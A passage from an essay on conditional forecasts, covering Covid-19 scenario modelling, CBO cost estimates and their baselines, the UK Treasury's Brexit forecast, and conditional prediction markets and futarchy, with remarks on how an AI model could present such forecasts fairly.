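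A pair of conditional forecasts offers some protection against making one outcome seem more likely, because it describes two. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, found that people who explained how one outcome might happen came to expect it more, but that explaining a different outcome as well reduced the bias. The protection probably depends on describing both outcomes in similar depth, so an assistant that spends three paragraphs on a bill passing and one line on it failing would probably lose much of it.

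### Crossed assumptions in the Covid-19 models

Epidemiologists made numerical projections for their scenarios and could compare them with real outcomes within months. In December 2020, researchers set up the US Covid-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which asked several teams to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths from the same assumptions and then combined the results. In most rounds, the organisers chose two uncertainties and two possibilities for each, which made four scenarios.

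Wack had tried the same design in France in 1970, crossing large or small supplies of natural gas with strict or liberal rules on oil imports. He found that it gave managers only obvious and conflicting strategies. The design suited the Hub better because the teams' models could estimate the consequences of each combination.

One round from the autumn of 2021 varied both a policy, vaccinating children aged 5 to 11, and an event nobody controlled, the arrival of a more transmissible variant. Officials could compare vaccination with no vaccination both with and without the new variant. *Impact of SARS-CoV-2 Vaccination of Children Ages 5–11 Years* (Borchering et al., 2023) reports that, without a new variant, vaccinating the children reduced projected cases across the whole population by about 7%.

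The same design would help with the confounded version of the minimum-wage example, in which a downturn both makes the bill more likely to pass and costs jobs. The simple pair was 40% if the bill passes and 25% if it fails, which makes a harmless bill look harmful. Crossing the bill with the state of the economy gives these chances of job losses:

| | Bill passes | Bill fails |
|---|---|---|
| Downturn | 50% | 50% |
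| No downturn | 20% | 20% |

Users can now see that the bill makes no difference in either economy. This works only if the forecaster has identified the right third factor, and it doubles the number of forecasts in the reply.

Fixed assumptions can go out of date quickly. In the spring of 2021, the Hub's four scenarios combined high or low vaccination with larger or smaller declines in precautions such as mask-wearing. Borchering and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling of Future COVID-19 Cases, Hospitalizations, and Deaths*, reported that the models projected a sharp fall in cases by July. But none of the scenarios included a variant as transmissible as Delta, which drove cases up that summer.

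Emily Howerton and colleagues (2023) examined the Hub's record in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for Informing Pandemic Response Under Uncertainty*. They compared the scenarios' assumptions about vaccination and variants with what happened, and the projections with reported cases, hospital admissions and deaths. This let them separate errors that arose because a scenario's assumptions didn't hold from errors in modeling what would follow from those assumptions.

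On average, the scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks before an unexpected variant made an important assumption wrong. While the assumptions held, the combined projection was consistently more reliable than any single model, and its ranges contained the real figures about as often as they should have. The best way of combining the models preserved the differences between their projections instead of averaging them out. An assistant could likewise report the range of economists' forecasts for each branch.

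The evaluation is the best evidence so far that conditional forecasts can be accurate when their conditions hold. But it couldn't test the scenarios that didn't happen. Once the United States had started vaccinating young children, nobody could observe the same winter without those vaccinations, so the projected 7% reduction in cases remained an estimate. Given the 22-week average, a conditional forecast should probably include its date and the developments that would make it obsolete.

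### Who chooses the scenarios?

In December 2021, the Omicron variant was spreading rapidly in Britain, and ministers were considering new restrictions in England. Modellers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine had built scenarios that combined different assumptions about how well Omicron evaded immunity and how well booster vaccines worked. Without further restrictions, the scenarios projected roughly 25,000 to 75,000 deaths in England over five months. All of them assumed that Omicron was as severe as Delta. Early reports from South Africa suggested that it might be milder, and the omission of that possibility led to a dispute.

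On 18 December Fraser Nelson, the editor of the conservative magazine *The Spectator*, asked on Twitter why there was no scenario with a milder Omicron. He pointed to an analysis by the bank JP Morgan, which suggested hospitals could cope with a milder variant without more restrictions. Graham Medley, who chaired the government's committee of epidemic modellers, replied, "What would be the point of that?" He said decision-makers were generally interested only in situations that required a decision. When Nelson pressed him, he added, "We generally model what we are asked to model."

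Medley had a reasonable point about the committee's job. Officials needed to know whether hospitals might be overwhelmed, and a government can prepare for a bad outcome without expecting it. The exchange also doesn't establish that officials asked only for alarming scenarios, or that they wanted them in order to justify restrictions.

But Nelson was right that a mild scenario would have informed the decision. One option was to leave people free to meet at Christmas, and its merits depended on how severe Omicron was. Readers noticed that the scenarios were conditional on restrictions, but every scenario also made the same assumption about severity. A minister could compare them all without seeing that the case for restrictions depended partly on that assumption.

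The government imposed no further restrictions in England. Studies published within days found that Omicron was less likely than Delta to put people in hospital, and modellers at the University of Warwick soon produced scenarios with several levels of severity. The scenarios the committee saw in December had deaths peaking at between 600 and 6,000 a day, but the peak was under 300. Omicron's mildness explains only part of the gap. Many people cut back on socialising that December, perhaps partly because of the warnings, so the projections may have been self-affecting forecasts.

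Organisations can also choose scenarios that protect what they already believe. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, describe a case at NASA's Johnson Space Center. A team chosen from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios that included commercial and foreign spaceflight. At a retreat in 2006, the centre's leaders, many of whom thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic, rejected the scenarios that extended beyond NASA and wrote their own. The discussions still eventually led the centre towards partnerships with industry. Chermack and colleagues also summarise a study of climate reports from 24 large Australian companies. The reports' methods and assumptions varied so much that a company could pick the scenarios that made it look good.

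A user's question often determines which scenario an AI assistant models. Someone who asks "how many jobs will the bill destroy?" has asked for a scenario with job losses, and an assistant that models only what is requested will provide one. It could also describe the plausible scenario that would most change the user's decision, such as one in which higher pay brings in more customers and employment rises. If a user asked only about the benefits, the assistant would add a scenario with job losses. It would still be choosing a scenario, but it could state its rule for choosing and apply that rule to both sides.

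## Official estimates of bills and referendums

Governments already publish conditional forecasts, such as "if this bill becomes law, the deficit will rise by this much". The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency created in 1974, produces them for the US Congress. The UK Treasury made a similar forecast before the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, but the Treasury worked for ministers who were campaigning to stay.

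### How CBO estimates a bill

CBO first projects federal spending, revenue and deficits over ten years under current law. In this baseline, Congress passes no new laws and temporary measures end on schedule. CBO then projects the same amounts with the bill in force and publishes the difference, known as the bill's score. In an example from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *A Short Primer on the Congressional Budget Office*, a programme would cost $100 billion under the baseline and $90 billion under a new bill, so CBO would score the bill as saving $10 billion.

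CBO takes each bill as written, without guessing how Congress might change it later, and aims for the middle of the range of possible outcomes. It doesn't estimate the bill's chance of passing. A score is therefore the difference between two conditional forecasts, one if the bill passes and one if it doesn't, and it is usually an expected amount rather than a probability. CBO says in its *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office’s Baseline Projections and Cost Estimates* that its estimates are only advisory and that it never makes recommendations.

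CBO intends its estimates as causal forecasts. Its analysts add the bill to a fixed projection of the economy, so a downturn can't make a bill look harmful just by making it more likely to pass. The research they rely on can still be confounded. If states tend to raise their minimum wages during booms, for example, studies of those states may understate the damage to jobs.

### The 2021 minimum-wage estimate

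In February 2021 CBO analyzed a real bill like the invented one on the minimum wage. It was backed by Democrats in Congress and would have raised the federal minimum in steps from $7.25 an hour to $15 by June 2025. In *The Budgetary Effects of the Raise the Wage Act of 2021*, CBO (2021) assumed the bill would become law at the end of March and estimated its effects compared with current law.

| Outcome | CBO's estimate |
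|---|---|
| Employment in 2025 | 1.4 million fewer workers (0.9%) |
| People in poverty in 2025 | 0.9 million fewer |
| Total pay of affected workers, 2021–2031 | $333 billion more |
| Federal deficit, 2021–2031 | $54 billion more |

Politicians responded the same day. In his office's *Scott Reacts to New CBO Minimum Wage Estimate* (2021), Bobby Scott, the Democrat who chaired the House labour committee, said the bill would raise pay for 27 million workers and lift nearly a million people out of poverty. He didn't mention the estimated loss of 1.4 million jobs. *$15 Minimum Wage Will Kill 1.4 Million Jobs and Devastate U.S. Economy* (2021), from Republican Rick Scott's office, cited the job losses and $70 billion of extra debt but left out the effect on poverty.

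Most of these numbers came fairly directly from CBO. The $70 billion is the $54 billion deficit plus $16 billion in interest, which CBO reported separately. The 27 million figure follows CBO less closely, because it combines 17 million workers who would otherwise earn less than $15 with 10 million who would earn slightly more, and CBO expected only "many" of the second group to benefit. Some of the 17 million would also lose their jobs.

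A conditional forecast for a $15 minimum wage that covered only job losses would have sounded like Rick Scott's press release, and one that covered only poverty would have sounded like Bobby Scott's. The Associated Press report *CBO finds $15 minimum wage would reduce poverty, increase federal debt* (Freking, Fram and Boak, 2021) did better by presenting the gains and losses together. An assistant could similarly include the main outcome that each side cites.

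It isn't always obvious which side an outcome helps. A larger deficit normally counts against a bill, but Bernie Sanders, the bill's Senate sponsor, called the estimated $54 billion increase good news, while saying he found it hard to understand, in his office's *Sanders Responds to CBO Report on $15 Minimum Wage*. Democrats wanted to pass the bill through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate but excludes measures whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A big effect on the deficit helped Sanders argue that the bill qualified. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, disagreed later that month, according to his office's *Sanders Statement on Parliamentarian’s Advice*.

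### Which middle of the range?

The figure of 1.4 million jobs also depended on using the mean of CBO's simulated outcomes. The median, which is as likely to be too high as too low, was 1.0 million. The mean was higher because there was a significant chance of very large losses. For instance, if losses of 0.5 million, 1.0 million and 2.7 million were equally likely, the median would be 1.0 million and the mean 1.4 million.

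In 2019, CBO had estimated that an earlier version of the bill would reduce employment by 1.3 million jobs, using median values for wage growth and for employers' response. The same method would have given 1.1 million in 2021, so the estimate would have fallen instead of rising. CBO had a good reason to switch to the mean, which takes account of unlikely but very large losses. But a supporter of the bill could reasonably prefer the median, and making a forecast conditional doesn't determine which to use.

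A range would have made the choice less important. CBO gave a one-third chance that the bill would eliminate between about zero and 1.0 million jobs and a one-third chance that it would eliminate between 1.0 million and 2.7 million, leaving a one-third chance of a result outside both ranges. Few politicians quoted these ranges, and some got them wrong. *GOP House Leader Kevin McCarthy Distorts Job Loss Estimates* (Nichols, 2021) explains that McCarthy warned of up to 3.7 million lost jobs, the top of a range in the 2019 report, while linking to the 2021 report.

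The conservative Heritage Foundation's *6 Bleak Consequences from CBO's Report on the $15 Minimum Wage* (2021) called 1.4 million the median estimate of job losses and added that losses were "unlikely to be much lower". CBO had used those words to compare how strongly employers respond to higher wages with its median estimate of that response. CBO thought job losses well below 1.4 million were quite likely.

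Some economists disputed the forecast. Kaplan's *CBO letter signals that Bernie Sanders' minimum wage bill may be able to pass through reconciliation* quotes the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, which argued that the typical study of low-wage workers finds almost no effect on employment. The economist Arindrajit Dube called CBO's conclusion "somewhat pessimistic" and questioned which studies it had included. CBO can be neutral and still be wrong about employers, so an assistant that quotes its estimate should also mention that economists dispute it.

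The estimates also depended on CBO's baseline, its forecast of what would happen without the bill. CBO explained that if wages grew more slowly than it forecast, a $15 minimum would affect more workers and eliminate more jobs. By 2021 Florida had voted for its own $15 minimum, so the federal bill would affect fewer workers. Partly because of baseline changes like this, CBO estimated in 2021 that the bill would reduce the number of people in poverty by 0.9 million, compared with its 2019 estimate of 1.3 million.

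### The 2025 tax act on two baselines

The choice of baseline had a much larger effect in 2025. President Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act on 4 July. The act made most of the temporary tax cuts from 2017 permanent, added new ones, and cut spending on programmes such as Medicaid, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes. CBO (2025) estimated that the act would add $3.4 trillion to deficits from 2025 to 2034. But the Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* (2025) reported that it would reduce them by $366 billion on a different baseline.

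The two estimates describe the same act but use different baselines. Many of the 2017 tax cuts were due to expire at the end of 2025. Under a current-law baseline they expire, so taxes and government revenue rise in 2026. Compared with that baseline, an act that keeps the cuts costs the government trillions in revenue. A current-policy baseline assumes that Congress would have kept the cuts anyway, so keeping them adds no cost.

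Suppose the total deficit over the ten years would be D if the tax cuts expired. The two estimates then imply these totals:

| Future | Ten-year deficit |
|---|---|
| The 2017 tax cuts expire (current law) | D |
| The 2025 act takes effect | D + $3.39 trillion |
| The 2017 tax cuts simply continue (current policy) | D + $3.76 trillion |

The act adds $3.39 trillion compared with the first row and saves $0.37 trillion compared with the last. The government borrows the same amount under the act whichever baseline Congress uses.

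The act counts as a saving on the second baseline because its spending cuts are larger than its new tax cuts. CBO (2025) estimated that a Senate version from late June would lower revenue by about $0.83 trillion and spending by about $1.34 trillion compared with current policy, for a net saving of $0.51 trillion.

The baseline also affected what the Senate could pass. Republicans had 53 seats and used reconciliation, which bars a bill from increasing deficits beyond the ten-year window unless 60 senators waive the rule. Swagel (2025) told a Democratic senator in a letter, *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance*, that the tax section of the Senate bill would increase deficits after 2034 compared with current law. He added in a footnote that it wouldn't do so on the baseline the Senate was using. With that baseline, Republicans could make the tax cuts permanent without paying for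 them.

### Who argued for each baseline

Lindsey Graham, the Republican chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, chose current policy as the baseline. He said in the committee's *Chairman Graham* that the 1974 budget law gave him the authority to decide. When Democrats objected on the Senate floor, the presiding officer said he had to rely on the committee's figures, according to The Hill's *Graham claims sole authority to decide if GOP megabill complies with budget laws*.

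Graham's allies argued that current policy was the more realistic baseline. The Tax Policy Center's *No Matter How Congress Labels It, Extending 2017 Tax Cuts Will Cost $4 trillion-plus* reports that Mike Crapo, who chaired the Senate's tax committee, held that letting people keep a tax cut they already have isn't a new cost. Roll Call's *‘Current policy’ debate dogs budget reconciliation efforts* (2025) quotes the Senate majority leader, John Thune, who denied that the baseline was "some bizarre new gimmick" and traced it to a Democratic budget chairman in 1977.

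Senate Democrats (2025) called it "budget fraud". They compared Republicans to tenants who expect a landlord to extend their lease for free because they have already been paying rent. Some House Republicans agreed. David Schweikert spoke of "intellectual and economic fraud", and the House budget chairman, Jodey Arrington, thought the Senate's plan set a dangerous precedent. Republican senator Bill Cassidy compared it to opening Pandora's box but voted for the plan.

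The best argument for measuring costs against current law is that it keeps estimates consistent over time. In 2017, Republicans made many of the tax cuts temporary to keep their official cost below $1.5 trillion, as Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) pointed out. The 2017 estimate therefore left out most of the cost of keeping those cuts after 2025. If Congress then treats extending them as free, that cost never appears in the official score of either act. Any party could make a permanent tax cut or spending programme look cheap by passing it for a few years and then extending it.

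Democrats had used the current-policy baseline when it suited them. At the start of 2013, Congress made most of President George W. Bush's tax cuts permanent but let them lapse for the richest households. CBO put the cost at nearly $4 trillion compared with current law. Writing for the Obama White House, Zients (2013) argued in *American Taxpayer Relief Act Reduces Deficits $737 Billion* that current law wasn't "a realistic perspective" and that current policy was the right comparison. The Tax Policy Center's *Today's Unsustainable Budget Policy* estimated a saving of $620 billion, also compared with current policy. "Current policy" is open to interpretation, since analysts have to decide which expiring measures Congress would have renewed.

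Democrats replied in 2025 that Congress's official estimates in 2013 had still used current law. The distinction is fair because the White House used current policy only to promote the act, while Graham used it to satisfy a Senate rule. But a voter who heard either claim faced the same problem. *Basing Budget Baselines* (2015), by former Obama official David Kamin, described the treatment of temporary tax cuts as a loophole that both parties abuse.

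Both parties also switched baselines in the 2025 debate. Many Democrats said that almost 17 million people would lose health insurance. CBO attributed 11.8 million of those losses to the Senate bill, and most of the rest would occur because temporary insurance subsidies were about to expire. Blaming the bill for that expiry assumes that the subsidies would otherwise have continued, which is a current-policy baseline. *Ahead of One-Year Anniversary, Chairman Graham Celebrates Passage of Historic Tax Cuts* (2026), from Lindsey Graham's office, credits the act with preventing a $2,300 tax increase on the average South Carolina family. That increase exists only under a current-law baseline, which Graham had rejected when counting the act's cost.

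Current law is the right baseline for voters if Congress would have let every tax cut expire without the act, and current policy is closer if Congress would have passed a simple extension a month later. Nobody could be sure what Congress would have done, but an assistant can give both estimates in a sentence only slightly longer than either party's version. It can say that the act adds about $3.4 trillion to deficits compared with letting the 2017 tax cuts expire, and reduces deficits by about $0.4 trillion compared with keeping the cuts.

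Some other disagreements about the act's cost were unrelated to this baseline. Opponents often added interest on the extra debt, bringing the current-law figure to about $4.1 trillion. The American Action Forum's *CBO Estimates the Fiscal Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill* puts the total at $5 trillion if Congress also makes ten of the act's temporary measures permanent. It adds that CBO's baseline dated from January 2025 and so left out Trump's later tariffs.

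The White House disputed the forecast itself. Its economists expected faster growth to cut deficits by $2.1 trillion to $2.3 trillion, the Washington Examiner reported. CBO's standard method excludes most of this effect because it assumes that a bill doesn't change the size of the economy in dollars. But the Tax Policy Center estimated that growth would recover only about 6% of the cost of extending the 2017 tax cuts. Evidence about growth could in principle settle this dispute, so an assistant should keep it separate from the one over baselines.

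### The Treasury's forecast of a vote to leave

On 23 May 2016, a month before Britain's referendum on EU membership, the UK Treasury published an economic forecast for the two years after a vote to leave. In its "shock" scenario, GDP after two years would be 3.6% lower than after a vote to remain, and unemployment would be 520,000 higher. In its "severe shock" scenario, GDP would be 6% lower and unemployment about 800,000 higher.

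The 3.6% was a difference from a baseline in which the economy grew by 4.3% over the two years, as Treasury & Risk's *Brexit Could Spark Yearlong Recession* (2016) explained. Many people took it to mean that the economy would shrink by 3.6%. In the milder scenario, according to the quarterly figures in City A.M.'s *Brexit could cut sterling by 15 per cent and cost 800k jobs*, output would fall by 0.1% in each of the first four quarters and then grow by 0.2% a quarter, so the economy would end the period slightly larger than it began.

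Those four small falls allowed the government to warn of a year-long recession. The economist Andrew Lilico, who supported leaving, pointed out that falls of 0.2% in alternate quarters, with no change in between, would have meant the same lost output but no recession, which is usually defined as two consecutive quarters of falling output. He also complained that the Treasury had dropped an option included in its earlier long-term study. Under that option, Britain would have left the EU but stayed in the European Economic Area and kept most of its access to the single market. He thought this might have caused almost no short-term loss.

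The Treasury's forecast depended on more than a vote to leave. Its milder scenario assumed that Britain would negotiate a trade agreement with the EU, according to the BBC's *EU referendum* coverage. The forecast also assumed that the government would give formal notice of leaving straight after the vote, as the prime minister, David Cameron, had promised. It did not account for any action that the Bank of England or the government might take to support the economy.

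The Treasury wasn't a neutral forecaster. The government was campaigning to remain in the EU, and a minister told the House of Commons that the Treasury's analysis was further evidence for the government's "firm belief" in staying (Parallel Parliament, 2016). Britain had an independent official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, and the Treasury used its forecast as the baseline. But that office had to base its forecasts on the government's existing policy, which was to remain, so it couldn't publish a forecast for leaving.

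Polls suggest that few people believed the government's figures. In June 2016, Ipsos MORI asked about the claim in the Treasury's earlier report that leaving would eventually cost each household the equivalent of £4,300 a year. Only 17% thought it was true, and 70% thought it false. In the same poll, 47% believed the Leave campaign's claim that Britain sent the EU £350 million a week, which the official statistics watchdog had called misleading.

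Remain voters were more likely than Leave voters to believe the broader warning. In a survey of more than 12,000 voters on referendum day, the pollster Lord Ashcroft found that 77% of Remain voters thought the wrong decision could be disastrous for the country, while 69% of Leave voters thought the decision probably wouldn't make much difference either way. This doesn't show why Leave voters were unconvinced. They may have distrusted the government, or they may have wanted to leave for other reasons and rejected a forecast that made their choice look economically harmful.

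### What happened after the vote

Britain voted to leave on 23 June. There was no recession in the two years that followed, and unemployment fell.

| | Milder scenario | Severe scenario | What happened by mid-2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Falls for a year, then grows slowly | Falls for a year, then barely grows | Kept growing |
| Unemployment | 520,000 higher than otherwise | About 800,000 higher than otherwise | Fell from about 4.9% to 4.0% |
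| The pound | Falls by 12% | Falls by 15% | Fell by more than 10% |

The Treasury was roughly right about the fall in the pound and the resulting rise in inflation, but badly wrong in predicting a recession. It is harder to tell whether it was also wrong about the effect of the vote, because nobody can observe how Britain would have done after a vote to remain.

Benjamin Born and colleagues (2019), in *The Costs of Economic Nationalism*, estimated the effect of the referendum result by comparing Britain with a combination of other countries whose economies had together closely tracked Britain's before the vote. By the end of 2018, British output was 1.7% to 2.5% lower than the comparison suggested it would otherwise have been. The result depends on how well those countries stand in for Britain. If the estimate is about right, the Treasury exaggerated the damage but got the direction right.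 Growth abroad was strong in 2017, so Britain's economy could still grow while producing less than it would have after a vote to remain.

A pair of conditional forecasts can therefore be fairly accurate about a policy's effect even when both forecasts are wrong. This only partly defends the Treasury, because it chose to warn of a recession after a vote to leave, which is a claim about what would happen and not just about the difference between leaving and staying.

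### The forecast, the condition and the side

The forecast was wrong partly because its conditions weren't met. The Treasury had assumed that Britain would give notice of leaving immediately and that the Bank of England would not help the economy. Cameron instead resigned the morning after the vote, and his successor, Theresa May, didn't give formal notice until March 2017. In August 2016 the Bank cut interest rates and began buying more bonds. It acted partly because it expected a slump, so this may also have been a self-affecting forecast.

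The Bank of England's forecast suggests that the condition wasn't the main problem with the Treasury's. In August 2016 the Bank knew the referendum result, who the new prime minister was and the size of its own stimulus, and it still expected growth of only 0.8% in 2017. Official statisticians first put the actual figure at about 1.8%. Households had kept spending more than the Bank expected. The Treasury seems to have made a similar mistake about how people would react to uncertainty, and a more precise condition wouldn't have corrected it.

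The government's support for one side in the campaign probably affected how ministers presented the numbers more than the numbers themselves. Forecasters outside the government also expected leaving the EU to make the economy smaller. *Brexit = lost jobs + inflation + low wages + big deficit*, published by the pro-Remain website InFacts, cites a 3% loss by 2020 estimated by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and a 3.5% loss by 2019 estimated by a British research institute. Charles Bean, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, reviewed the Treasury's analysis, according to Public Finance's *EU exit will see economy shrink and unemployment increase, Treasury warns*.

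The Treasury's choice of scenarios is harder to defend. It showed voters a bad outcome and a worse one, but none in which Britain left smoothly or the Bank of England cushioned the shock. InFacts noted that the Treasury also left out some even worse possibilities, such as investors refusing to buy government bonds, so it hadn't simply picked the most frightening scenarios. But the government wanted to win the referendum, which gave it an obvious reason to leave out every mild one.

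An assistant would be in a similar position if a user asked about a bill to regulate AI companies. Its developer would have a stake in the answer, so users might reject even an accurate forecast. Quoting several outside forecasts and naming who made them would probably help more than a carefully worded condition.

### How official forecasters can be checked

CBO's main defence against charges of bias is that it follows rules set in advance. A 1985 law specifies how to build the baseline, so CBO can't choose a new one to suit each bill. Graham's decision showed that Congress can set the baseline aside for its own purposes, but CBO still published estimates on both baselines, so anyone could compare them. An assistant could likewise use current law as its default and mention another baseline whenever it would change the answer substantially.

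CBO also publishes its methods. CBO (2025) lists six common sources of uncertainty in its estimates, including vague wording in bills, people's responses and the baseline. For minimum wages, CBO offers an online tool that lets users enter their own policy and see the effects on earnings, employment, family income and poverty. Because users choose the condition and get several outcomes at once, the tool avoids two of the problems with a single conditional pair.

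The Treasury published its methods too. The National Audit Office's *HM Treasury's economic analysis in the lead-up to the referendum* later examined the systems and processes behind the figures. The audit office stressed that any estimate of the effects of leaving was highly uncertain, but it didn't assess the Treasury's assumptions or results. An audit of that kind can find careless work, but it can't show whether a careful forecaster chose slanted scenarios.

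A stronger test is to compare forecasts with what happened, as CBO regularly does for its economic forecasts. It has found them about as accurate as those of the White House and private forecasters. These reviews mostly test the baseline and provide little evidence about the accuracy of CBO's estimates for particular bills. For instance, the 2021 minimum-wage bill never became law, so the estimate of 1.4 million lost jobs can't be checked directly.

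Forecasts for large new programmes are easier to check because the programmes start from nothing. *The CBO's Crystal Ball* (Sherry Glied and colleagues, 2015) compared CBO's forecasts for the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, with the results in 2014. CBO had overestimated enrolment in the new insurance marketplaces by 30% and underestimated enrolment in Medicaid by about 14%. It still came closer than many other prominent forecasters.

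The condition changed in that case too, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that states could refuse the law's expansion of Medicaid. CBO then issued new estimates. When CBO updates its baseline, it also divides the changes into those caused by new laws, the economy, and everything else, including errors in its methods. This lets readers tell how much of a missed forecast came from a change in the law and how much from a mistake about the consequences.

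## Conditional questions on prediction markets and forecasting platforms

People who forecast wrongly lose money on prediction markets and points on sites such as Metaculus, while CBO's analysts keep their salaries when an estimate turns out wrong. Both kinds of site sometimes ask if-then questions, and the penalty for error should make them a good source of honest conditional forecasts for an assistant to quote. But people who follow these sites have argued for more than ten years about whether the gap between two such forecasts is evidence of what a policy would do.

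### Refunded bets and conditional pairs

A conditional market takes bets on an outcome and refunds them if the condition isn't met. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2022), in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, explains this with a treaty to cut carbon emissions. One person stakes $9 that emissions will rise over the next ten years, and another stakes $1 that they won't. If the treaty becomes law, the winner takes both stakes. If it doesn't, each person gets their money back. If betting settles at those odds, they imply a 90% chance that emissions rise given that the treaty becomes law. A second market, with refunds if the treaty does become law, estimates the chance that emissions rise without it.

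The refund is what makes the price conditional. Suppose a contract pays $1 if job losses follow the minimum-wage bill, and buyers get their money back if the bill fails. A buyer's expected profit is then:

P(A) × (P(Y|A) − price)

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the bill passes and a 40% chance of job losses if it does. Someone who buys at 35 cents expects to make 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 cents, and someone who buys at 45 cents expects to lose 1.5 cents. Trading should therefore bring the price to 40 cents, whatever the bill's chance of passing.

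Metaculus uses points instead of money and calls its version a conditional pair too. The pair links two ordinary questions, one for the condition and one for the outcome. Forecasters enter two probabilities for the outcome, one assuming the condition question resolves as yes and one assuming it resolves as no. Once the condition is settled, Metaculus annuls the forecasts for the branch that didn't happen and scores the rest when the outcome is known.

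In 2022, the price on a play-money market implied an 18% chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. Dynomight used two other markets, on a launch and on a no-fly zone, to calculate a 5.4% chance of a launch without a no-fly zone. The obvious reading, which Dynomight thought was probably right, is that a no-fly zone would more than triple the risk because NATO and Russian planes would clash. But Dynomight pointed out that the same prices could arise if the declaration had no effect by itself. It might just reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and likely to send tanks as well.

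### A common cause in seven futures

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders H., 2015) gives an invented example in which the right answer is known. Hillary Clinton is running for president against Jeb Bush, and people bet in a market on whether North Korea will attack a US city with a nuclear weapon. There are seven equally likely futures, and in each one the choice of president does not affect whether the attack happens.

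| Number of futures | Kim Jong-un | Election winner | Nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays in power | Clinton | Yes |
| 1 | Stays in power | Clinton | No |
| 1 | Stays in power | Bush | Yes |
| 1 | Stays in power | Bush | No |
| 1 | Overthrown | Clinton | No |
| 2 | Overthrown | Bush | No |

Clinton wins in three futures, and an attack follows in one of them. Bush wins in four, and an attack follows in one. Traders who know this will price an attack at 1/3 if Clinton wins and 1/4 if Bush wins, so Clinton looks more dangerous by about eight percentage points. But if someone stepped in and chose the president, an attack would still happen in two of the seven futures, so the causal forecast is 2/7, or about 29%, for either candidate.

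Whether Kim stays in power affects both the election and the attack. Clinton wins half the time if Kim stays and a third of the time if he falls, so a Clinton victory raises the probability that Kim is still in power from 4/7 to 2/3. The theorem of Boeken and colleagues does not cover this case, because it assumes that nothing other than the forecast influences both events.

Some readers found the example contrived. One pointed out that the gap disappears once traders know whether Kim has survived, since the chance of an attack is then the same under either president, one half if Kim survived and zero if he didn't. Anders H. replied that traders have to bet before they know. He also described the example as a sanity check on whether a method finds no effect when a choice has none, and conditional markets fail it.

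One remedy is to open separate markets for each possible state of the common cause and average their forecasts, weighting each by the probability of that state. If Kim is the only common cause, this takes four conditional markets. With ten such factors, it would take 2,048, nearly all of which would end in refunds. A commenter replied that far fewer markets would be enough if each factor directly affected only a few others, but traders would still have to agree on what the factors were.

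Forecasters on question platforms have the same difficulty. A staff member of the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, describes it in *Forecasting*. When the institute asks people to assume that a policy is in force by a given year, they reasonably consider what kind of world would have adopted it. For example, a government might pause AI development only after a serious accident, so a forecaster who assumes the pause will expect other bad news.

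Telling forecasters to hold everything else equal doesn't solve this. The post argues that a future in which only the policy changes can't occur, so nobody can score a forecast about it. A platform can therefore usually score P(Y|A), but not P(Y|do(A)).

### Futarchy and the two coins

Confounding would do limited harm if people treated conditional prices as one piece of evidence among many, but the economist Robin Hanson wants governments to act on them directly. Under his proposal, called futarchy, voters and their representatives choose a measure of national success. Traders then bet on what that measure will be with and without each proposed policy, and the government adopts a policy if the price is higher with it. This is close to Weber's division between ends and means, except that traders judge the means instead of social scientists.

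Futarchy seems to avoid the problem in the North Korean example. If the choice depends only on market prices, Kim's fate can affect it only through those prices. Anders H. agreed that this would work in theory if the government committed in advance to follow the market and reversed all bets on the losing option. He noted that the government could then use only one measure of success, because it can't promise to follow two markets that might favor different options. For a minimum wage, supporters and opponents would want different measures.

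In 2025 Dynomight argued that letting the market make the decision doesn't work either, and gave an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. There is a 59% chance that coin B always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. Coin A is therefore the better choice for getting heads, by one percentage point. People bet on whether each coin will land heads. When betting closes, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds all bets on the other.

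Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money site Manifold, ran this as a real market and added that, 24 hours before the close, everyone would learn what coin B was. The price of coin B rose to 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* (2025), an article from the site's newsletter, even though everyone knew that its chance of heads was 59%.

The traders were acting sensibly. If coin B turns out to always land heads, its price rises, the organiser flips it, and someone who bought at 80 cents collects $1. If it turns out to always land tails, its price collapses, the organiser flips coin A instead, and the buyer gets the 80 cents back. Because the buyer either wins or gets a refund, the bet is worth nearly $1.

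The newsletter accepted the result but compared it to gerrymandering, a real danger that designers can guard against. It argued that the test was artificial because real traders never know the odds so exactly, and real policies don't reveal their effects just before the decision. It also reported a second experiment, in which Manifold's users played a best-of-seven match of rock, paper, scissors by betting on which move would lead to victory. They won 4–3 against an opponent who fixed his moves in advance. The newsletter conceded that this wasn't a meaningful test. Users who picked moves at random would have won half of such matches.

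### Hanson's reply

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson responded to a later post by Dynomight that discussed Bailey's market. Dynomight accepted in that post that the market's prices were right by the time it closed. Coin B's nature was public by then, so flipping the coin with the higher price was the correct decision.

But Dynomight also described a second version, in which the bias can last until the close. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. On a 1, betting ends at once and the organiser flips the coin with the higher price. On a 2, everyone learns what coin B is. The market is then as likely to close before the secret comes out as after. If U is the fair price of coin B while the secret holds, the expected profit from buying it must be zero:

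0.5 × (0.59 − U) + 0.5 × 0.59 × (1 − U) = 0

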